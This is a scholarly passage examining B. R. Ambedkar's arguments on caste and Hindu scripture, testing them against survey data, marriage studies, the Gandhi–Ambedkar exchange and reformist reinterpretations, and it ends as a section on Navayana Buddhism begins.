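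He ends by claiming that Hindus are the only people who have made a social order sacred, and that European feudalism, for example, was purely social. That is wrong. In the eleventh century, Bishop Adalbero of Laon taught that God's house was divided into those who pray, those who fight and those who work, and American preachers later used the Bible to defend slavery. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that few other religions have ranked hereditary groups in such detail in texts of such high standing.

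### The student paper of 1916

Ambedkar had explained caste differently in "Castes in India", where he defines it by endogamy (marriage within the group) alone. He points out that Indians had long practised exogamy, or marriage outside one's clan, so something must have imposed endogamy on them.

Suppose a group forbids outside marriage and has equal numbers of marriageable men and women. A widow or widower then has no spare partner, and may marry outside the group or take a partner meant for someone else. The group can burn the widow with her husband or forbid her to remarry. It can ask the widower to stay celibate, but it doesn't want to lose him, so it finds him a bride among girls not yet old enough to marry. Ambedkar concludes that widow-burning, enforced widowhood and child marriage served to keep castes closed. He argues that Hindus praised these customs because they practised them,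 and added the philosophy afterwards to "gild the pill".

Brahmins observed all three customs most strictly, so he infers that they closed themselves off first. Other groups copied them, and the groups nearest to the Brahmins copied the most. Groups that copied no one were shut out and had to marry among themselves. He summarises the process as "Some closed the door: Others found it closed against them." Castes also expelled members for breaking rules or thinking new thoughts, and because no other caste would admit these outcasts, they became new castes.

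The argument about numbers is ingenious but incomplete. Widows could marry widowers, which would remove most of the surplus without any of the three customs. Many lower castes allowed widows to remarry and still stayed endogamous. The customs may come more from men's wish to control women and inheritance than from a need to balance the numbers of men and women. The idea that caste spread through imitation and exclusion does not depend on these customs.

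### Whether the two accounts fit together

In his 1916 paper, Ambedkar argued that Manu only codified caste, but he already thought that belief had come to sustain it. He wrote that caste was so embedded in Hindu minds that it needed "no prop but belief", like a weed on the surface of a pond. He added that an institution has to establish itself before belief can become its foundation. This largely fits *Annihilation of Caste*, and Ambedkar evidently saw no conflict, because in 1944 he wrote that he had meant to work the paper into a new edition of the book.

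In 1936 Ambedkar had much more faith in preaching against the sanctity of caste than he had in 1916.

The other disagreement is more serious. In the 1916 paper, a group can become a caste whatever its members believe. In Ambedkar's example, if Hindus, Muslims, Jews and Christians all refuse to marry Parsis, then Parsis must marry one another. The same applies to a caste whose members lose their faith in the Shastras while the castes around them keep theirs, because they can't marry out unless someone in another caste will marry them. According to The Leaflet's *‘Caste, its Genesis and Mechanisms’*, the 1916 paper's main lesson is that people made caste and can therefore unmake it. That is a fair reading, but the paper also implies that people would have to unmake it together, and that changing one mind at a time might have little effect.

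### Castes among Muslims, Sikhs and Christians

Some Hindus told the reformers that Muslims, Sikhs and Christians had castes too. In part 19 Ambedkar replies that caste means less to them. A Muslim or Sikh who is asked what he is can satisfy the questioner by naming his religion, but a Hindu has to name his caste as well. Other communities also have ties that hold their castes together. Most importantly, he says, caste among them "has no religious consecration". It is only a survival from the past, and a Muslim's religion does not prevent him from breaking it.

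This reply weakens part 20, because if caste survives among people whose religion does not sanctify it, it can survive without belief in the Shastras. The Sikhs are a difficult case for him, because he tells Hindus to follow Guru Nanak, the founder of Sikhism, in denying the Shastras' authority. Nanak's followers have denied that authority for centuries, and their official code of conduct tells them to marry without regard to caste, yet Sikh families commonly marry within their own caste.

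Ambedkar later described caste among non-Hindus as much stricter than he had in part 19. There he had said that the idea of excommunication was foreign to Muslims. But in *Pakistan or the Partition of India*, he quotes a 1901 census report on Muslims in Bengal, where some groups were as endogamous as Hindu castes and expelled members who married out. In a draft essay on Christian converts, he wrote that caste governed the life of Christians as much as that of Hindus.

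Ambedkar could answer that these castes survive because Hindus surround them. Converts brought caste with them, and they still deal with neighbours and employers who observe it. This is plausible for Indian Christians but less so for Pakistan, where most Hindus left in 1947. Many Pakistani families still marry within their biradari, a kinship group that often works like a caste. Cousin marriage, which is very common there, may partly explain this.

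Caste among Muslims sometimes had religious support too. The Hanafi school of Islamic law, which most Indian Muslims follow, lets a woman's guardians object to a husband of unsuitable lineage or occupation, and some Indian scholars applied this to caste. Muslims could therefore justify caste under Islamic law, though many of them thought it contrary to the spirit of the Quran.

The Indian state adopted a version of Ambedkar's argument in part 19 of *Annihilation of Caste*. A government order of 1950 limited Scheduled Caste status to Hindus and a few Sikh castes, on the view that other religions did not recognise caste. Parliament later extended the status to all Sikhs and Buddhists of Dalit castes, but not to Christians or Muslims. In 2007 a national commission led by the judge Ranganath Misra recommended dropping the religious restriction, arguing that caste existed in almost all Indian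 communities whatever their beliefs.

### What Indians told the Pew Research Center

*Religion in India* (Sahgal, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which Pew, an American polling organisation, asked Indians of every religion the same questions about caste. Pew interviewed 29,999 adults face to face between November 2019 and March 2020. Its probability sample covered about 98% of the adult population, and 86% of the people it approached took part. Interviewers could not work in the Kashmir Valley, so the Muslim figures leave out Kashmiris.

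Nearly all respondents, whatever their religion, placed themselves in an official caste category. This does not refute Ambedkar's remark that a Muslim doesn't volunteer his caste, because interviewers asked for it. The marriage question is a better test. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes about caste* (2021) reports that 64% of Indians said it was very important to stop women in their community from marrying into another caste, and 62% said the same of men. The table gives the answers about women by religion, along with the share who would accept a Dalit neighbour, a question asked only of people outside the Scheduled Castes and Tribes. The Christian figure for marriage comes from Maryknoll Magazine's *Pew Study* (2021), a report on the survey.

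| Religion | People interviewed | Very important to stop women marrying out of caste | Would accept a Dalit neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindus | 22,975 | 64% | 72% |
| Muslims | 3,336 | 74% | 69% |
| Christians | 1,011 | 34% | 83% |
| Buddhists | 719 | Under half | Too few asked |

The figures for Muslims count against the argument in part 20. Muslims, for whom the Shastras have no authority, were more opposed to marriage between castes than Hindus were, and slightly less willing to live beside a Dalit.

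The figure for Christians seems to fit Ambedkar's argument better, but geography may explain much of it. Many Indian Christians live in the south, where only 35% of all adults thought it very important to stop men from marrying outside their caste, compared with 82% in central India. About a quarter of Christians also belong to Scheduled Tribes, which are outside the varna order. Some converts still experience caste discrimination. According to Maryknoll Magazine, 12% of converts to Christianity told interviewers they had faced it in the past year. This figure is rough, because the sample of about a thousand Christians must have included few converts.

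Of the Buddhists interviewed, 89% were Dalits, and most Indian Buddhists descend from people who converted with Ambedkar or after him. Pew Research Center reports majorities against marriage between castes in every major caste group, including Dalits, but fewer than half of Buddhists took that view. These Buddhists therefore seem less opposed to such marriages than other Dalits, as Ambedkar hoped. Conversion may have changed their minds, or the families who converted may already have cared less about caste.

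Pew also found that 68% of people who said religion was very important in their lives thought it very important to stop women from marrying outside their caste, compared with 39% of everyone else. This large gap is the survey's best support for a link between religion and caste. But even if religion explained the whole gap, and all Indians came to think like the less religious group, the national figure would fall from 64% to 39%, so about three-fifths of the opposition would remain. Religion's effect is probably smaller than the gap, because the comparison does not adjust for the greater opposition among older, rural and less educated Indians.

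The question was also about the importance of religion, not belief in the Shastras. A Hindu may pray every day and never think about Manu. The answers therefore don't show how many Hindus think God ordained caste, the belief on which Ambedkar's argument depends.

### How families choose

People's answers to a pollster may differ from what they do when their child marries. In the India Human Development Survey, one woman in twenty had married outside her caste. Srinivas Goli, Deepti Singh and T. V. Sekher (2013) found about one in ten in the National Family Health Survey of 2005–06. They compared broad categories such as Scheduled Caste, which husbands and wives reported separately, so some couples counted as mixed may belong to the same category but have answered differently. On either figure, about nine in ten marriages or more were within caste.

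In *Marry for What?* (2013), the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo, Maitreesh Ghatak and Jeanne Lafortune measured how much families would give up to marry within their caste. They interviewed nearly 800 families who had placed matrimonial advertisements in a Bengali newspaper, and inferred their preferences from how they ranked the replies. They estimated that a bride's family would accept a man with no education over one with a master's degree to avoid marrying outside its caste. The families mostly preferred to marry within their own caste, and showed little interest in marrying into a higher one.

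In practice, families rarely had to make such sacrifices, because nearly everyone preferred their own caste and each caste had plenty of educated and suitable candidates. The economists concluded that growth alone would not weaken the preference. The study did not examine why families wanted their own caste, but its result bears on Ambedkar's argument. A custom that requires so little sacrifice may not need a strong religious belief behind it, and may last because nobody has much reason to go against it.

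Parents usually arrange the match, so their beliefs may matter more than the couple's. In *Whose Education Matters?* (2020), Tridip Ray, Arka Roy Chaudhuri and Komal Sahai found that the education of the bride and groom had no clear effect on whether they married across caste, but the education of the groom's mother did. Part 20 tells reformers to free every man and woman from the Shastras, but a couple who no longer believe in them may still have to persuade a mother who does, or who worries about what the neighbours will say.

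### Hindus overseas

Hindus who left India took their scriptures with them, so they offer a test of the other half of the prediction. In 1916 Ambedkar quoted the sociologist S. V. Ketkar's warning that caste would become a world problem if Hindus migrated. By then British planters had shipped more than a million Indian labourers to colonies such as Trinidad, Guyana, Mauritius and Fiji. *Caste in Overseas Indian Communities* (1967), a collection edited by Barton Schwartz, describes how caste lost much of its influence on marriage in most of these places within a few generations. Labourers of different castes shared ships and barracks and did the same work, there were far fewer women than men, and no caste council could punish anyone.

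Most of these Hindus kept their religion. In Trinidad they continued to have Brahmin priests and still recite the Ramcharitmanas, a retelling of the Rama story with lines about Shudras that Dalit groups in India protest against. So caste decayed while reverence for the texts survived, and this is probably the strongest evidence against part 20. Ambedkar might reply that the plantations did by force what no reformer could do in an Indian village. That reply is true, but it concedes that social conditions can break caste without a change of belief.

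Caste has persisted more among migrants who left India more recently, often as students and professionals. In a 2020 Carnegie Endowment survey of about 1,200 Indian Americans, roughly half of the Hindus identified with a caste, and those born in India were more likely to do so than those born in the United States. Identifying with a caste doesn't show whom they marry, but these migrants can keep in touch with relatives in India and look for a spouse there, which plantation labourers could rarely do.

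### Cause and justification

The evidence that belief in scripture keeps caste in place is weak. Caste persists among Muslims and Sikhs who reject the Shastras, and it declined among overseas Hindus who kept them. Religious people are more attached to caste than others, but many Indians for whom religion matters less are attached to it too. Scripture can still justify caste by giving people a reason to offer when somebody objects, even if they would observe caste just as much without it.

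Ambedkar could make a more defensible claim, that habit, family pressure and self-interest keep caste going from day to day, and scripture protects it when reformers attack. In part 21 he says the hardest reforms are those that ask people to go against their religion, and in part 19 that Muslims and Christians do not face this difficulty over caste. A Sikh reformer can quote Nanak against caste, while a Hindu reformer has to explain away Manu. The high Muslim figure shows that having scripture on the reformers' side is not enough to change people. It might still make their work easier, but the survey can't show whether it does.

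Ambedkar's moral critique depends only on whether the texts justify caste, not on whether belief in them keeps caste in place, because it judges the ideal that the texts set out. Similarly, a constitution that protected slavery would be bad even in a country where nobody owned slaves.

Two other parts of Ambedkar's case do depend on the causal claim. One is his advice in part 20 that reformers attack the Shastras before anything else. If caste rests mainly on family pressure and closed marriage markets, reformers might achieve more by protecting couples who marry out, or by giving people sources of help outside their caste. The other is the utility test. Ambedkar lists the harm that caste does to Indian society, but he can blame scripture for that harm only to the extent that scripture helped cause it.

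## Whether the scriptures can be reinterpreted instead of rejected

In part 20 of *Annihilation of Caste*, Ambedkar calls it a quibble to argue that the Shastras mean something better than people suppose, and he tells reformers to deny the texts' authority. Many Hindus who disliked caste thought this would only alienate the people they needed to persuade. They wanted to show other Hindus that scripture had never required caste, so that people could give it up and remain Hindus. The Arya Samaj, Gandhi and modern followers of the Upanishads all tried some version of this approach.

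### Varna by worth

Dayananda Saraswati, a monk from a Brahmin family, founded the Arya Samaj in 1875 to bring Hindus back to the Vedas. In the creed reproduced in eSamskriti's *Teachings of Dayanand*, he calls the four Vedas the infallible word of God and the supreme authority in all things. But he counts only the hymns as Veda, not the prose works that tradition attaches to them. He accepts later books, including Manu's, only where they agree with the hymns, so he could reject law-book verses that assign caste by birth.

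Saraswati could not discard the Purusha Sukta, because it is a hymn. In his main book, *Light of Truth* (1984), he read it as a comparison, in which Brahmins serve society as the mouth serves the body. He joked that if Brahmins had really come out of a mouth, they would be round. The publisher notes that people regard the book as the Bible of the Arya Samaj.

Dayananda held that a person's varna depends on his qualities and work. He wanted examiners to assign it at about age twenty-five for men and sixteen for women. Before that, all children would go to boarding schools where princes and beggars ate the same food and wore the same clothes. A Brahmin's ignorant son would become a Shudra, and a Shudra's learned son a Brahmin. If parents lost an only child to another varna, the authorities would give them a child who belonged in theirs.

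Supporters of this view like to cite the story of Satyakama in the Chandogya Upanishad. He wants to study the Veda, and when a teacher asks about his lineage, he admits that his mother, a servant, does not know who his father was. The teacher accepts him, saying that only a Brahmin would have told the truth. Reformers conclude that honesty made the boy a Brahmin. Shankara, the eighth-century philosopher whose school of Vedanta became the most influential, concluded that the boy's honesty showed the teacher he could not have been born a Shudra. The story allows both readings. The law books are much harder to read as the reformers do, because they prescribe the sacred thread for a Brahmin boy at about seven, long before anyone could judge his learning.

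### Old labels and the need for force

Ambedkar answers the Arya Samaj in parts 15 to 18. He asks why anyone should be called a Brahmin or a Shudra if worth is what counts, since European societies honour scholars and soldiers without giving them permanent labels. He argues that all Hindus associate the four names with a ranking by birth, and will keep thinking of people that way as long as they use the names. He calls the old names "a snare" because he thinks new ideas need new ones.

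Ambedkar also raises practical objections to the reformers' scheme of sorting people into four varnas by worth. He says nobody has explained how to make people of high birth and little worth give up their status. The reformers would also have to abolish four thousand castes before they could sort anyone into varnas, so their scheme cannot be the means of abolishing caste. He compares it with Plato's *Republic*, which sorts people into three classes by whether appetite, courage or reason rules them. He objects that people do not fall into a few kinds, because each person has a different combination of abilities.

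Some people would step outside their assigned varna, and Ambedkar thinks only punishment could stop them. His example is Shambuka, a Shudra whom King Rama kills in the Ramayana for practising austerities forbidden to his varna. Ambedkar does not blame Rama personally. He says a king whose realm rested on the four varnas was bound to kill him.

This objection works only if varna restricts what people may do. If "Brahmin" simply described someone who teaches, no king would need to enforce it, but the label would add nothing to the word "teacher". Dayananda clearly wanted more than a description, since he planned examinations and a redistribution of children. He had also dealt with whether women would have a varna of their own, a question Ambedkar says the reformers overlooked. The scheme implied women priests and women soldiers, and Ambedkar thought it would take a bold person to predict that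 Hindu society would accept them, though India now has both.

A stronger objection follows from part 14, where Ambedkar discusses equality in general. He says a person's abilities depend on physical heredity, upbringing and education, and his own efforts. Rewarding effort may be just, but if society also rewards the advantages people start with, it selects "the privileged" rather than the able. In a society with caste, an examination for varna would mostly put Brahmins' sons back in the Brahmin varna. Dayananda's boarding schools were meant to prevent this, though they could not have removed all the advantages of having learned parents.

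In the speech, Ambedkar finds varna by worth "utterly repellent". A few months later, in his reply to Gandhi, he still rejects Dayananda's version but calls it "sensible" and inoffensive. By then he was using it to make Gandhi's version look worse. The Arya Samaj has kept the idea, and its *Vedic Dharm Aptitude Test 2 Curriculum* (2022) includes a unit on varna as the "Classification of Society".

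Reformers also cite the Bhagavad Gita, in which the god Krishna says that he created the four varnas according to people's qualities and work (4.13). In "Philosophy of Hinduism", Ambedkar quotes this verse alongside 3.35, where Krishna says that it is better to do one's own duty badly than another's well. Ambedkar calls the Gita "Manu in a nutshell" and sees no point in choosing between the two. Verse 3.35 does fit varna by birth better than varna by aptitude, since a man whose varna depended on his aptitude would not often be better at the work of another. Defenders reply that Krishna means the duty that suits a person's nature, which may differ from his skills.

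### Gandhi's reply

Gandhi reviewed the speech in his weekly, *Harijan*, in July and August 1936, and Ambedkar reprinted the articles in later editions. Gandhi conceded that caste Hindus had treated Untouchables inhumanly, and that Ambedkar had found "ample warrant" in their scriptures for the beliefs behind this. But he denied that everything printed as scripture is scripture, and wrote that the smritis contain much that can never be the word of God. He held that true scripture concerns eternal truths, and that nothing counts as God's word unless reason can test it or a person can experience it spiritually. He thought the best interpreters of scripture were saints rather than scholars.

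Gandhi then separated caste from varna. He called caste a harmful custom that has nothing to do with religion. He held that varna teaches each person to earn a living by his ancestral calling, provided the calling serves human welfare. He considered all callings equal, so a scavenger who does his work well has the same merit as a Brahmin, and a varna that claims to be superior breaks the law of varna. He also argued that a religion should be judged by the best people it has produced, and named Chaitanya, Tukaram and Vivekananda among others. He wrote that every known living faith would probably fail Ambedkar's standard.

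Sant Ram, the secretary of the Lahore society, objected to Gandhi's ideal of varna in a letter that Gandhi published. He said that ordinary people could not tell varna from caste, since both stopped them from marrying and dining with outsiders, and that Gandhi's ideal gave them an excuse to keep caste. He compared using the Shastras against caste to trying "to wash mud with mud". Gandhi answered that a Hindu who rejects the Shastras is no longer a Hindu, just as a Muslim who rejects the Quran is no longer a Muslim.

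This answer is hard to reconcile with Gandhi's own test. If reason and conscience decide which passages come from God, they have more authority than the passages. A jurist who followed Manu would have classed Gandhi with Ambedkar, as a man who used argument to set aside the sources of dharma. Both men let morality overrule a text, but they disagreed about whether to keep calling the rest of scripture sacred and whether the part worth keeping includes hereditary callings.

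Ambedkar first attacked the hereditary calling by pointing out that Gandhi's own family had not kept to it. Gandhi's caste were traders, but his forebears had become ministers of state, he had trained as a lawyer, and his youngest son worked for a newspaper owner and had married a Brahmin's daughter. Ambedkar also asked whether a woman must be a prostitute because her grandmother was one, which is unfair, since Gandhi had limited his law of varna to callings that serve human welfare. He asked two better questions: whether a man must follow his father's trade if he has no talent for it, and whether he must do so if it no longer pays. Gandhi did not answer either in his articles. Ambedkar concluded that Gandhi's varna was caste under another name, and so a step back from Dayananda's.

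### Saints and good masters

When Gandhi charged him with using doubtful texts, Ambedkar replied that he had taken them all from the writings of B. G. Tilak, a nationalist leader and respected Sanskrit scholar. Gandhi had a point about some of them, since Debroy could not trace two of the verses. But Ambedkar's main answer was that authenticity made no difference. Most Hindus, he said, were too illiterate to know what the Shastras contained, let alone which verses were later additions. They believed what they had been told, that caste was a religious duty.

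Ambedkar argued that the saints had not changed this because none of them ever attacked caste. Jnandev, a thirteenth-century Marathi saint, tried hard to get the Brahmins of Paithan to recognise him as one of them. Eknath, a later saint whom a film of the day praised for dining with Untouchables, taught that bathing in the Ganges removed the pollution of their touch. The saints preached that people were equal in the eyes of God, which Ambedkar called "a very different and a very innocuous proposition". Hindus also learned that only saints might break caste rules, so they honoured the saints without imitating them.

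Some saints did attack caste, and Ambedkar had already named Ramanuja and Kabir in part 22 as workers for its abolition. Basava, a twelfth-century minister in the Kannada country, founded a movement that rejected caste, and tradition holds that its members arranged a marriage between a Brahmin's daughter and a leatherworker's son. The king had the fathers killed. But the Lingayats, who follow Basava, later divided into castes of their own, so his example supports Ambedkar's view that such teaching had little lasting effect.

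Ambedkar accepted that a religion should be judged by its best followers, but asked why Hinduism had so few good followers and so many bad ones. He reasoned that either most Hindus could not be taught morality, which he refused to believe, or they had learned a wrong ideal and the saints had become good in spite of it. Another possible explanation is that people fall short of good ideals through habit, fear and self-interest. Every religion has more ordinary members than saints.

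Ambedkar also objected to Gandhi's hope that caste Hindus would treat the lower castes better. He argued that a slave may have a better or a worse master but never a good one, because the relationship itself is wrong. In the same way, even a kind high-caste man needs someone below him to be high-caste. Gandhi could reply that his varnas had no ranks. Ambedkar's objection would still apply to caste as it existed, and Gandhi would have to explain how hereditary callings could stay equal when some of them meant clearing other people's excrement.

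### Riddle 22

The idea that all selves are one gave reformers a moral foundation that did not include varna. The monk Vivekananda preached it in London in the 1890s, arguing that if the same self is in everyone, whoever injures another person injures himself, and nobody can claim privilege by birth. Ambedkar discusses this idea, though not Vivekananda, in Riddle 22, the most generous chapter of *Riddles in Hinduism*.

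Ambedkar begins by arguing that an elected government cannot be democratic if the society beneath it is not. Ministers and civil servants come from that society, and if they put their own class first, they will bend the law in its favour. His draft has two blank spaces for quotations from Dewey, which Stroud identified from pencilled brackets in Ambedkar's copy of *Democracy and Education*. In one quotation, Dewey says that a division between privileged and subject classes also harms the privileged, whose culture becomes sterile. In the other, he says that a group with interests of its own tries to protect what it has instead of widening its relationships.

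Democracy therefore depends on people treating one another as equals and allowing others the liberty they claim for themselves. Ambedkar says that only fraternity, not law, can sustain this attitude, and that without fraternity, liberty and equality would destroy each other. He thinks fraternity comes from religion, and that democracy did not grow in India because Hinduism teaches division into varnas instead.

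Ambedkar then adds that Hindu thought produced an idea with more democratic potential than fraternity. To isolate it, he divides Hindu thought into three strands:

| Strand | Ambedkar's summary |
|---|---|
| Brahmaism | All this is Brahma; I am Brahma; you too are Brahma. The world is real |
| Vedanta | Brahma is the only reality and the world is unreal; schools differ on how the individual soul is related to Brahma |
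| Brahmanism | The four varnas, the infallible Vedas, and sacrifice as the only way to salvation |

Ambedkar defends Brahmaism against two criticisms. The first is that it is arrogant to say "I am Brahma". He replies that many people suffer from a sense of inferiority and need to assert their worth, and that the speaker has to grant the same standing to everyone else. The second is that nobody can know Brahma. He accepts that this may be true, but thinks the idea has social consequences anyway. If all persons are parts of Brahma, they are equal and must have the same liberty. He considers this a better foundation than the belief that we are all children of God, because it makes democracy "an obligation of one and all".

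Ambedkar's riddle is why Brahmaism had no social effect. He rejects the excuse that it is only philosophy, since he thinks philosophies arise from the problems of life and ought to help rebuild society. He says the Brahmins accepted the doctrine but never asked how they could then support inequality between Brahmin and Shudra or man and woman. He is harshest on Shankara, who taught that Brahma pervades everything and still upheld caste. The chapter ends without solving the riddle. Stroud found that Ambedkar, in his handwritten title, asks why Brahma "was not allowed" to become the basis of dharma, which suggests that he suspected more than an oversight.

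### Whether one self makes equal persons

The step from a shared self to equal rights is weaker than Ambedkar suggests. "All this is Brahma" covers animals as well as people. In the Gita (5.18), Krishna says that the wise see the same in a learned Brahmin, a cow, an elephant, a dog and a man who cooks dogs, but nobody concludes that animals should have equal political rights. The argument for democracy also has to assume that people should be treated according to the self they share, not their differences in body and character, and an orthodox Hindu could deny that.

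Shankara held that distinctions of varna belong to the everyday world and disappear only for someone who has realised that the self is one. Until then the rules apply, including the rule that a Shudra may not study the Veda. By Ambedkar's own table, Shankara belongs under Vedanta, which holds that the world is unreal, so the contradiction Ambedkar finds in him is less clear than Ambedkar claims.

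But Ambedkar's scheme also leaves out Ramanuja, whose example helps his case. Ramanuja, the eleventh-century founder of a rival school of Vedanta, held that the world is real and that souls are parts of Brahma, which is nearly what Ambedkar calls Brahmaism. He objected that Shankara's followers could not consistently keep Shudras from the knowledge of Brahma if that knowledge came only from hearing the truth about oneself. So at least one orthodox thinker asked Ambedkar's question some eight centuries before him, though Ramanuja used it to refute Shankara's philosophy and kept the ban on Shudras.

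The German Indologist Paul Hacker argued that the ethic of the one self is mostly modern. In his view, Vivekananda began to derive duties to others from "thou art that" after meeting the philosopher Paul Deussen in 1896. Deussen had told a Bombay audience three years earlier that the saying explains why we should love our neighbours as ourselves. The older texts do offer some support for this ethic. In the usual translation, the Isha Upanishad says that someone who sees all beings in himself will feel no revulsion towards any. Even if Hacker is right about the history, a modern use of an old idea may still be good.

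### Scraping and chipping

Ambedkar judges the Upanishads more harshly in "Philosophy of Hinduism". He says the way of life in them meant withdrawing from the world and destroying desire through asceticism. He quotes the biologist T. H. Huxley, who thought the results hard to distinguish from idiocy, and the Indian revolutionary Lala Hardayal, who told young men to read Rousseau and Marx instead. He concludes that the Upanishads had no effect on how Hindus treated one another.

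Ambedkar gives one reason for this, which partly answers the question he leaves open in Riddle 22. He argues that the philosophers of the Upanishads thought it enough to know the truth, but that people must also love it before it changes what they do. A philosophy has to become a religion, which for him means "a Working Ethic". This explains why a doctrine might fail to spread, but not why the Brahmins who studied it most closely were so content with caste. Their interest in keeping their rank is the more obvious reason for that.

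In part 24 of *Annihilation of Caste*, Ambedkar tells Hindus that they may not need to borrow liberty, equality and fraternity from abroad, because he has heard that they could draw such principles from the Upanishads. He says he is no authority and cannot say whether they could do so without "considerable scraping and chipping". They would have to remove a good deal. "Thou art that" comes from the Chandogya Upanishad, which also teaches that people who behave badly will be reborn as dogs, pigs or Chandalas (5.10.7). "I am Brahma" comes from the Brihadaranyaka, where the next few lines describe how Brahma created the Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Shudras. A reformer would have to keep one passage and reject another close to it, for reasons that come from outside the text.

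### Whose understanding counts

Ambedkar replies to all these readings that what matters is how the people have understood the Shastras. He is right about this as an explanation of behaviour. If villagers close a well because they think God requires it, a scholar's better translation doesn't change why they did it.

Ambedkar's argument is less convincing as a reason against offering Hindus a new reading of the Shastras. He says that most Hindus knew the Shastras only by report, so a different report might have changed their minds. The difficulty was that they trusted Brahmins to do the reporting. That has changed somewhat, since fewer than one Indian in ten could read in 1931 and about three in four could by 2011. But people who can read the texts can also discover what is in them, which helps Ambedkar's side at least as much as the reinterpreters'.

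American opponents of slavery disagreed in a similar way about the United States Constitution. William Lloyd Garrison thought it protected slavery and burned a copy in public in 1854. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, came to think that its words did not support slavery and that abolitionists should claim it. Most judges understood it as Garrison did, but Douglass's reading was still useful because it let people oppose slavery without renouncing their country. Americans eventually abolished slavery by amending the text after a war. Hindus have no procedure for amending the Veda, so reinterpreters can never settle the question that way, and the old reading stays available to anyone who wants it.

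### Whether every old religion would fail

Gandhi warned that no living faith could pass Ambedkar's test, and he was partly right. In Leviticus, God lets the Israelites buy foreign slaves and leave them to their children, and the Quran regulates slavery without abolishing it. For centuries, most Christians and Muslims read these passages as permitting slavery. Buddhism has a problem too, because Sri Lanka's largest order of monks admits only men of one high caste.

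This did not persuade Ambedkar. He wrote that one madman should take no comfort from the existence of another, and that the only question was whether his standards were right. He added that he could bear an imperfect society, but not one that cherished wrong ideals, or one that had right ideals and refused to bring its social life into line with them. He wrote that his quarrel with Hinduism was over its ideals, not its followers' imperfect conduct. That charge applies to another faith only if it too teaches a wrong ideal, such as inequality. Manu claims that God made Shudras to serve others, which goes further than permitting people to own slaves.

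The comparison also helps Gandhi. Nearly all Christians came to regard slavery as a sin while still treating the Bible as sacred, so popular understanding of a scripture can change completely. Ambedkar relied on this possibility when he rebuilt Buddhism, setting aside passages of its canon that he thought unworthy of the Buddha. If that method is legitimate, Gandhi could use it on the smritis. Ambedkar would probably answer that he had much less to remove from the Buddhist canon than Gandhi would from the smritis.

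### What reform from within has done

The Arya Samaj's record on caste is mixed. Sant Ram and other members founded the Lahore society in 1922 because their fellow members still married within caste. In March 1936 the society wrote to Ambedkar that leading Hindus, including the prominent Arya Samajist Hans Raj, had dissociated themselves from its invitation to him. Ambedkar doubted the letter because another man on the list had just invited him to stay at his house. But in 1937 the colonial legislature passed an act validating marriages between Arya Samajists of different castes, and couples who marry against their families' wishes still use Arya Samaj temples.

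Gandhi's views on caste also changed. He defended it in the 1920s as a source of social stability but called it harmful in 1936. By 1946 he would allow weddings at his ashram only if one partner was an Untouchable. His reading of scripture was flexible enough to permit this, but few of his followers went as far.

The best counterexample to Ambedkar's claim that the Upanishads had no social effect comes from Kerala. Narayana Guru belonged to the Ezhavas, a caste whose touch and even approach the higher castes treated as polluting. He taught, in Shankara's tradition, that the self is one in everyone, and concluded that humanity has one caste. In 1888 he consecrated a temple to Shiva, which only Brahmins were supposed to do. His followers built schools as well as temples, and the Ezhavas became one of the better educated castes in India, although most of them still marry within the caste.

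The ruler of Travancore, where Narayana Guru had worked, opened the state's temples to Hindus of every caste in November 1936, a few months after the exchange between Gandhi and Ambedkar. Gandhi celebrated this as a victory for reform. But Ezhava leaders had been discussing mass conversion since Ambedkar announced that he would leave Hinduism, and the government had good reason to fear losing them. It is hard to say how much of the change came from a better reading of scripture and how much from the threat of conversion.

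Ambedkar's test in part 20 was marriage between castes. By that measure reinterpretation has achieved little, since only about one marriage in twenty crosses caste lines. Nobody knows whether rejecting the Shastras would have done better, because very few caste Hindus have tried it.

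## Navayana Buddhism as a rebuilt system of values

Several hundred thousand Untouchables, most of them Mahars like Ambedkar, gave up the Shastras at Nagpur in October 1956, though few caste Hindus did. He still wanted them to have a religion. Twenty years earlier he had told reformers to replace a religion of rules with a religion of principles, and he spent his last years making one out of Buddhism. He called it Navayana, the "new vehicle", because older schools of Buddhism also call themselves vehicles.

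Ambedkar had known about the Buddha since his schooldays, when K. A. Keluskar gave him a biography of the Buddha that Keluskar had written. The India Forum's *Political Radicalism of Ambedkar's Spirituality* quotes his later remark that this was how he turned to the Buddha. But even after he announced in 1935 that he would leave Hinduism, the religion he considered most seriously was Sikhism, according to the historian Eleanor Zelliot, whom Ahsan (2026) cites in *From the Pali Turn to The Buddha and His Dhamma*.

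### Four conditions for a religion

In *Buddha and Future of His Religion*, an essay for the journal of the Maha Bodhi Society in May 1950, Ambedkar sets out what the modern world needs from a religion:

1. It must supply the morality that holds society together, because law only keeps a minority in order.
2. It must agree with reason, which he treats as another name for science.
3. Its moral code must recognise liberty, equality and fraternity.
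4. It must not make poverty holy. Rich people may do well to give up their wealth, but he thinks that calling poverty itself blessed perpetuates vice and crime.

Ambedkar says Buddhism is the only religion he knows that meets all four conditions, but he doesn't show this, since he compares it in detail only with Hinduism. The fourth condition also fits awkwardly with an order of monks who live on alms. He answers that the Buddha forbade monks to own property because owners find it hard to think freely.

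It is uncertain where Ambedkar got the three principles in the third condition. In a 1954 radio talk, quoted in volume 17 of the collected edition, he denied borrowing them from the French Revolution and said he had derived them from the Buddha. If so, Buddhism would be expected to meet the condition. But he had defended the same principles in "Philosophy of Hinduism" by citing European authorities such as Laski. He probably drew them from more than one source and then found them in the Buddha's teaching, or read them into it.

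Ambedkar thought the time for founding religions had passed, so he had to choose an existing one. He saw an advantage in Buddhism because, as he read the Buddha, followers were free to "chip and chop" his teaching. He cites the Mahaparinibbana Sutta, an account of the Buddha's last days, but the permission there is much narrower. The Buddha tells the monks that they may drop the lesser rules after his death. They could not agree on which rules those were, so they kept them all. In the *Riddles*, Ambedkar had accused the Brahmins of changing and chopping their religion. He could defend Buddhists who do the same by saying that they have their founder's permission and needn't pretend that nothing has changed.

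### A Buddhist Bible

In the essay, Ambedkar also calls for a single portable gospel, with a short life of the Buddha, some dialogues, a collection of verses, and ceremonies for birth, initiation, marriage and death. He wanted its language to have a "hypnotic effect" because, although he insisted on reason, he believed that people must love a truth before it changes what they do.

Ambedkar wrote Navayana Buddhism's central text, *The Buddha and His Dhamma*, himself. It came out in 1957, after his death, and its publishers later said it had become almost the Bible of Indian Buddhists. Hancock (2022), in *New Buddhism for New Aspirations*, describes it as a single text for new Buddhists to read and follow. Few of them could read it at first. Ahsan points out that Ambedkar wrote it in English, which most of his followers were only beginning to learn.

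The book's *Introduction* sets out four problems in the received account of the Buddha:

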